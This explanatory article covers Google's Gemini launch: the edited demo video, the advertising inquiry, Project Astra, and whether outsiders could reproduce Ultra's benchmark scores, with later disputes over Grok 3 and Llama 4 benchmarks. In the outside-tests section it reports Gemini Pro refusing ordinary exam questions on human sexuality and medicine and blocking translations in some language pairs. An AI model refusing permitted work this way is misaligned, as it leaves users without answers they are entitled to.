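Gemini probably wrote the answers. On 7 December Vinyals posted that all the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened. In the post, quoted in Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand*, he added that the video showed what products built with Gemini "could look like" and that Google had made it "to inspire developers". He also demonstrated Gemini answering similar combinations of pictures and text in Google's developer software. TechCrunch, which called the video "faked" in its headline, accepted that Gemini appeared to have produced the responses.

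Shortening does not explain every difference. In the video, the voice says "I know what you're doing!" before naming rock, paper, scissors, and its clue for Australia mentions the Great Barrier Reef. Neither is in the outputs that Chen published. Google must have taken those lines from other runs of the model or changed the wording, but the post does not show which.

Gemini did not respond as quickly as the video showed, and Google disclosed this from the start. But it gave no figures, so viewers could not tell how much waiting time it had removed. Ars Technica explained that running pictures and text through a large model took so much computation that processing live video was largely impractical at the time. This was one of the clues that first made experts suspicious.

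The interaction shown in the video was not real either, and Google's disclosures were weakest on this point. Olson objected that Google seemed to promise a smooth spoken conversation with a model that watched events as they happened. In making the video, people decided which frames mattered and what hints to type, whereas a live assistant would have to notice for itself that a gesture was complete or that a game had begun. A reader of Tom's Hardware defended Google in a comment, arguing that the company had skipped only the conversion of speech to text and of video to stills, and that Gemini had still done the reasoning. That is a reasonable defence of skipping the conversions, which are routine, and Google also gave Ultra still frames on its video benchmarks. But it does not account for the human choice of frames and hints.

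The missing part would also have set Gemini apart. The BBC and Ars Technica judged Gemini about as good as GPT-4 at handling still pictures, and Olson reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had reproduced many of the demonstrated abilities with the paid version of ChatGPT.

Google's descriptions of the video varied. CNBC's *Google faces controversy over edited Gemini AI demo video* (2023) quotes a statement of 8 December that called it "an illustrative depiction of the possibilities of interacting with Gemini". Three days later Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, told a conference that it was "completely real". Robison (2023), in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*, reports that she gave two reasons: the prompts and responses were real, and Google had disclosed the shortening. Her reported reasons did not address the use of typed prompts or still frames.

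A Google spokesperson asked TechCrunch to change the word "faked". TechCrunch refused, arguing that nobody would have minded if Google had opened the video by calling it a stylised version of its tests. Some Google staff also criticised the video. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg and The Information, reports that one employee thought it made getting impressive results from Gemini look unrealistically easy.

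### The advertising inquiry

The National Advertising Division, one of the US advertising industry's self-regulatory bodies and a unit of the non-profit BBB National Programs, opened an inquiry into the video as part of its routine monitoring. Google had also placed the video on Gemini's web page. The division asked whether the video accurately showed how Gemini responded to voice and video prompts, and how quickly, but not who had written the answers.

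On 12 September 2024, nine months after the launch, BBB National Programs announced in *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) that Google had agreed to unlist the video on YouTube, which removed it from search results, and not to post it on other channels. People can still watch it alongside the blog post that explains how Google made it.

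The division did not rule on the merits, so it never found that the video was misleading. For compliance purposes, it treats the claims as if it had recommended that Google drop them. According to Kelley Drye, the division was not concerned that the video would mislead people who saw it together with the post. The post's explanation had been available since the first day, but most viewers would have had to open the video's description and follow a link to find it.

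### Project Astra and live video

Google demonstrated live interaction in May 2024 with Project Astra, a prototype assistant that answers spoken questions about what a camera sees. This time, it said how the footage was recorded. According to a transcript on the language-learning site VoiceTube, the keynote presenter introduced a video in two parts and said that "each part was captured in a single take in real time". Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* also describes one continuous take on a phone and another on prototype glasses. Bailey's *Project Astra is the Future of AI at Google* quotes a press report in which Hassabis swears that the video was not "faked or doctored in any way". A single take rules out removing the delays, but it doesn't show how many takes Google recorded.

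Hassabis (2024), in *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*, called a conversational response time "a difficult engineering challenge". To respond quickly enough, the Astra prototype encoded video frames continuously, merged them with speech into a timeline of events and stored that timeline for quick recall. MIT Technology Review tried Astra in a closed-door demonstration in December 2024 and found it stunning, but still saw "a gulf between polished promo and live demo".

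9to5Google's *‘Gemini Live’ lets you talk to Gemini as Google demos ‘Project Astra’* (2024) reported that Google had promised to let the public turn on the camera during spoken conversations later that year. But the first users did not get the feature until 22 March 2025, according to 9to5Google's *Google is still rolling out Astra camera and screen sharing* (2025), more than 15 months after the "Hands-on" video. Android Central's *Google is rolling out video and screen sharing support for Gemini Live* (2025) reported that it went first to paying subscribers on Android phones. Google made it free to all Android users on 16 April, according to Engadget's *Gemini live video and screen sharing is now free for Android users* (2025), and extended the free version to iPhones in May.

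## What outsiders could check, and how laboratories have reported results since

The public could not use Ultra when Google published its scores, and later had only a few months to try it. Hsiao (2024) announced in *Bard becomes Gemini* on 8 February, nine weeks after the claim, that Google was renaming Bard as Gemini and offering Ultra in a paid version, Gemini Advanced, for $19.99 a month. Google had refined the model with fine-tuning and human feedback before release, so subscribers probably did not get exactly the model that produced the December scores.

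On 15 February Google declared Ultra generally available on Vertex AI, its cloud service for building AI products, but only "via allowlist", meaning developers needed Google's approval. OODA Loop's *Google makes more Gemini models available to developers* (2024) remarked that general availability doesn't usually work that way. The same day, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, a newer model that it said performed at Ultra's level. Business customers got Ultra in Google's office software on 21 February, according to Google's *Release updates*.

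Google switched Gemini Advanced to 1.5 Pro on 14 May, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini Advanced now uses 1.5 Pro as Google details more Extensions* (2024). Subscribers had had access to Ultra for 96 days. Hsiao (2024) wrote in *Get more done with Gemini* that more than a million people had signed up in that time. Ultra therefore had many users, but nearly all of them would have reached it through a chat window.

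In *Gemini Ultra API Release*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user wrote after the May update that some cloud customers still had access to Ultra. It is unclear when that access ended. Google Cloud's *Model versions* lists Gemini 1.0 Pro as retired on 21 April 2025, but does not include Ultra among its retired models.

### What a rerun would have needed

An outsider needs the same model version, prompts, sampling settings and test items to repeat a benchmark score, and Google supplied some of each.

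| Needed | What Google provided | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A chatbot from February 2024, and developer access for approved customers | The version tested in 2023 |
| Prompts | The number of solved examples for most tests | The full wording, and the number of examples for DROP |
| Sampling settings | The number of answers sampled per MMLU question | The threshold for accepting the majority answer |
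| Test items | Mostly public benchmarks | Natural2Code, the YouTube speech set and video clips that had gone offline |

The 90.0% on MMLU would have been the hardest score to reproduce. An outsider could have chosen a threshold but could not have known whether it matched Google's. Running the method on the whole test set would also have taken up to about 465,000 answers, which is feasible through a developer interface but not in a chat window. The 5-shot score of 83.7% needed only one answer per question, so an approved developer could have checked it fairly easily.

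### Outside tests of Gemini Pro

Outside researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the software company BerriAI tested Gemini Pro between 11 and 15 December 2023, within days of the launch. They used ten datasets to compare it with GPT-3.5 Turbo (the model behind the free ChatGPT), GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, an open model from the French start-up Mistral, and they released their code. Pro scored slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo overall and far below GPT-4 Turbo, but above Mixtral on every task.

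AIPressRoom's *Google Gemini is not even as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo* (2023), a reprint of a VentureBeat article, gives the team's first MMLU scores. These scores rank the two cheaper models in the opposite order from Google's published 5-shot scores.

| Model | Google's table, 5-shot | Carnegie Mellon team, 5-shot | Carnegie Mellon team, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 71.8% | 64.12% | 60.63% |
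| GPT-3.5 | 70% | 67.75% | 70.07% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 80.48% | 78.95% |

Both cheaper models scored lower than in Google's table, GPT-3.5 by about two points and Pro by almost eight. The team offered two explanations for Pro's drop. Pro picked option D far too often, which they took as a sign that Google had not trained it much on multiple-choice questions. Pro also refused some questions on safety grounds, in subjects such as human sexuality and professional medicine, and the team marked refusals as wrong.

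The scoring procedure may account for part of the gap. The usual 5-shot test counts only the probabilities of the four answer letters, so a model cannot refuse. A developer who sends the same question through Google's service gets the text that the model and its filters produce, which can be a refusal. The outsiders' scores are therefore a better guide to what a customer would have received, though Google's kind of score is a better measure of the model's knowledge.

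Pro still beat all the GPT models at sorting words and at a puzzle about matching brackets, and GPT-3.5 Turbo when answers were very long. In translation, it outscored both GPT models in 8 of 20 languages, but it often blocked its answers in about ten language pairs.

In reply to VentureBeat, a Google spokesperson cited the company's own technical report, in which Pro outperformed GPT-3.5. The spokesperson also cited Ultra's 90.04% and quoted the report's passage on contamination at length, but did not object to the team's method or explain the different scores. The Decoder's *Google Gemini Pro falls behind free ChatGPT, says study* concluded that AI needed neutral institutions or processes for benchmarking.

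Pro did much better in another outside test, Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that LMSYS (2024), a research group, ran with the University of California, Berkeley. Users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes produce Elo ratings like those in chess. A model rated *d* points above another should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. In early 2024, Synthedia's *Google Bard Gets Gemini Pro in 40 Languages* reported a rating of 1215 for Bard with Gemini Pro, second only to GPT-4 Turbo at 1249. By the formula, users would prefer GPT-4 Turbo only about 55% of the time.

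But the versions of Gemini Pro that developers could use were rated only 1122 and 1114. Bard would beat them in roughly 63% of contests, a large gap between systems with the same name. Bard could search the web, and Tom's Guide's *Claude takes the top spot in AI chatbot ranking* (2024) noted that the ranking can favour models with that ability. The model may also have been different. Jeff Dean had used the word "scale" when referring to Bard's new version, and The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* read this as a hint that it was larger than the earlier Pro. An outsider who wanted to check "Gemini Pro" in January 2024 therefore had to specify the version.

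### Outside tests of Ultra

Ultra got much less scrutiny. It was still missing from Chatbot Arena in late March 2024, according to Tom's Guide, although the ranking accepted models that the public could use only as a service. In Google's February launch announcement, Hsiao wrote that outside raters preferred Gemini Advanced to "leading alternatives" in blind comparisons. The announcement did not name the alternatives or give the number of raters or the margin. Google had made nearly the same claim in December about the free Bard with Pro, in *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini*.

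The newsletter Understanding AI compared Ultra with the paid version of ChatGPT two weeks after Ultra's release. Its article *Gemini Advanced is not that advanced* reported that ChatGPT did better on several tasks and that Gemini clearly won none. Gemini answered that a pound of bricks weighs the same as two pounds of feathers. It also chose the wrong side in all four attempts at a problem with a hand-drawn seesaw, where one child was twice as heavy as the other but three times closer to the middle. ChatGPT chose correctly all four times. When given an article with about a dozen planted mistakes, ChatGPT usually caught three to five and Gemini one or two.

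One writer chose these tasks, and he warned against sweeping conclusions. Some of the riddles had been circulating since early 2023 as questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong, so OpenAI may have trained later models on them. If so, GPT-4's success on those riddles would have the same weakness that Google suspected in its HellaSwag score. The writer made up the seesaw drawing and proofreading tasks himself, so this doubt does not apply to them.

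In a larger test, Gill, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Gemini Advanced and ChatGPT 4.0’s Performances on the Ophthalmology Resident*, gave both chatbots 259 practice questions for trainee eye doctors. ChatGPT answered 148 correctly (57%) and Gemini Advanced 121 (47%), while human users of the question bank averaged 65%. The difference between the chatbots is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On 67 questions, Gemini also needed a second prompt asking it to pick a letter as if in an exam, compared with 27 for ChatGPT.

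It is unclear whether the paper tested Ultra. It compares products rather than models, and its only relevant date is 1 May 2024, two weeks before Google changed the model behind Gemini Advanced.

No outside group appears to have published a rerun of any substantial part of the 32 benchmarks on Ultra, so the scores still depend on Google's own reporting. The hands-on tests are evidence against Ultra being clearly better than GPT-4 in use, but they provide little evidence about whether Google's scores were accurate.

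### Which MMLU score survived

Within three months, the laboratories had gone back to reporting results on the ordinary 5-shot version of MMLU. In February 2024, Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 listed Ultra's 5-shot score, 83.7%, beside the new model's. Anthropic used the same figure in March when it announced Claude 3, whose largest version, Opus, scored 86.8%. The choice suited Anthropic, since Opus's score was below the 90.0% reported for Ultra, but it was also fairer, because both models' scores were 5-shot.

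The claim about human experts lasted longer. The 2024 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, a widely read annual survey, repeated that Ultra was the first language model to reach human-level performance on MMLU. In November 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Ultra* page still called it the first to outperform human experts, a year and a half after subscribers lost access to the model.

### The Grok 3 and Llama 4 disputes

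In February 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched its model Grok 3 with a chart that, like Google's launch chart, compared models scored by different methods. The chart showed results on AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. It included scores from a majority vote over 64 answers for xAI's models, but only the single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini-high. OpenAI employees objected that the missing score changed the comparison, and Grok 3 did score lower than o3-mini-high when each had one attempt. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similar charts, though those had compared OpenAI's models with one another.

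Two months later, Meta advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, by then renamed LMArena, for Llama 4 Maverick. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that ranking, and Meta released a different version for download. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but the ranking's operators said it should have made the difference clearer, and they revised their rules. The released version then ranked 32nd.

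The rules that LMSYS published in 2024 already limited the public ranking to models that third parties could use. A company could also have LMSYS test an unreleased model under an anonymous label and receive the rating privately, with a sample of the votes on request. The policy did not limit the number of these tests, so a company could try several versions, learn what voters liked, and release the version that scored highest. That version's rating would then be partly due to luck.

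Even an accurate label can fail to identify a specific version of a model. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, described a new version of OpenAI's chatgpt-4o-latest that had just reached second place in the same ranking. That name is an alias for whatever model ChatGPT is using, so the model it refers to changes over time, and OpenAI's only notes on the new version were a single tweet. Google Cloud also has aliases that move automatically to each new stable version.

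### Google's later rules

When Google announced Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it said the model's leading scores did not depend on majority voting or other techniques that raise the cost of an answer. The technical report that followed, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), states that every Gemini score comes from a single attempt per question unless it specifies otherwise. On small benchmarks, Google averaged several runs, which makes a score steadier but, unlike voting, does not raise it.

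Google also ran the Gemini 2.5 tests through AI Studio, its public service for developers, using the default sampling settings, and listed the exact name of each model. Anyone with an account could obtain the same model versions and settings, whereas for Ultra outsiders had lacked the model version and some of the settings.

The comparisons with rivals remained weaker. Google took most competitors' scores from the competitors' own publications, so differences in prompting could still affect the results. For some benchmarks it used outside leaderboards, including the company Scale's leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Google noted that DeepSeek's results on that exam covered only the questions without pictures, and that the older Gemini 2.0 models were tested on an earlier edition. On another test, Vibe-Eval, it used Gemini to grade the answers.

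Outsiders can repeat a closed model's scores only while its maker keeps the model running. Google Cloud scheduled Gemini 2.5 Pro for retirement on 17 June 2026, exactly a year after its stable release, and requests to a retired model typically return an error. This limit does not apply to models with downloadable weights, such as Llama.

### Who checks now

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for buyers, and Epoch AI, a research group, routinely run models themselves and test competing systems with the same procedure. This avoids the main fault of Google's launch chart. But they need access to a model to test it, so they could not have tested Ultra in December 2023, when outsiders had no access to it.

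The European Union's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results, and to give it to regulators on request. This requirement covers capability scores as well as safety tests, and has applied to new models since August 2025, with an exemption for some open models. The Act does not require companies to publish the results or let outsiders reproduce them before advertising a record score.
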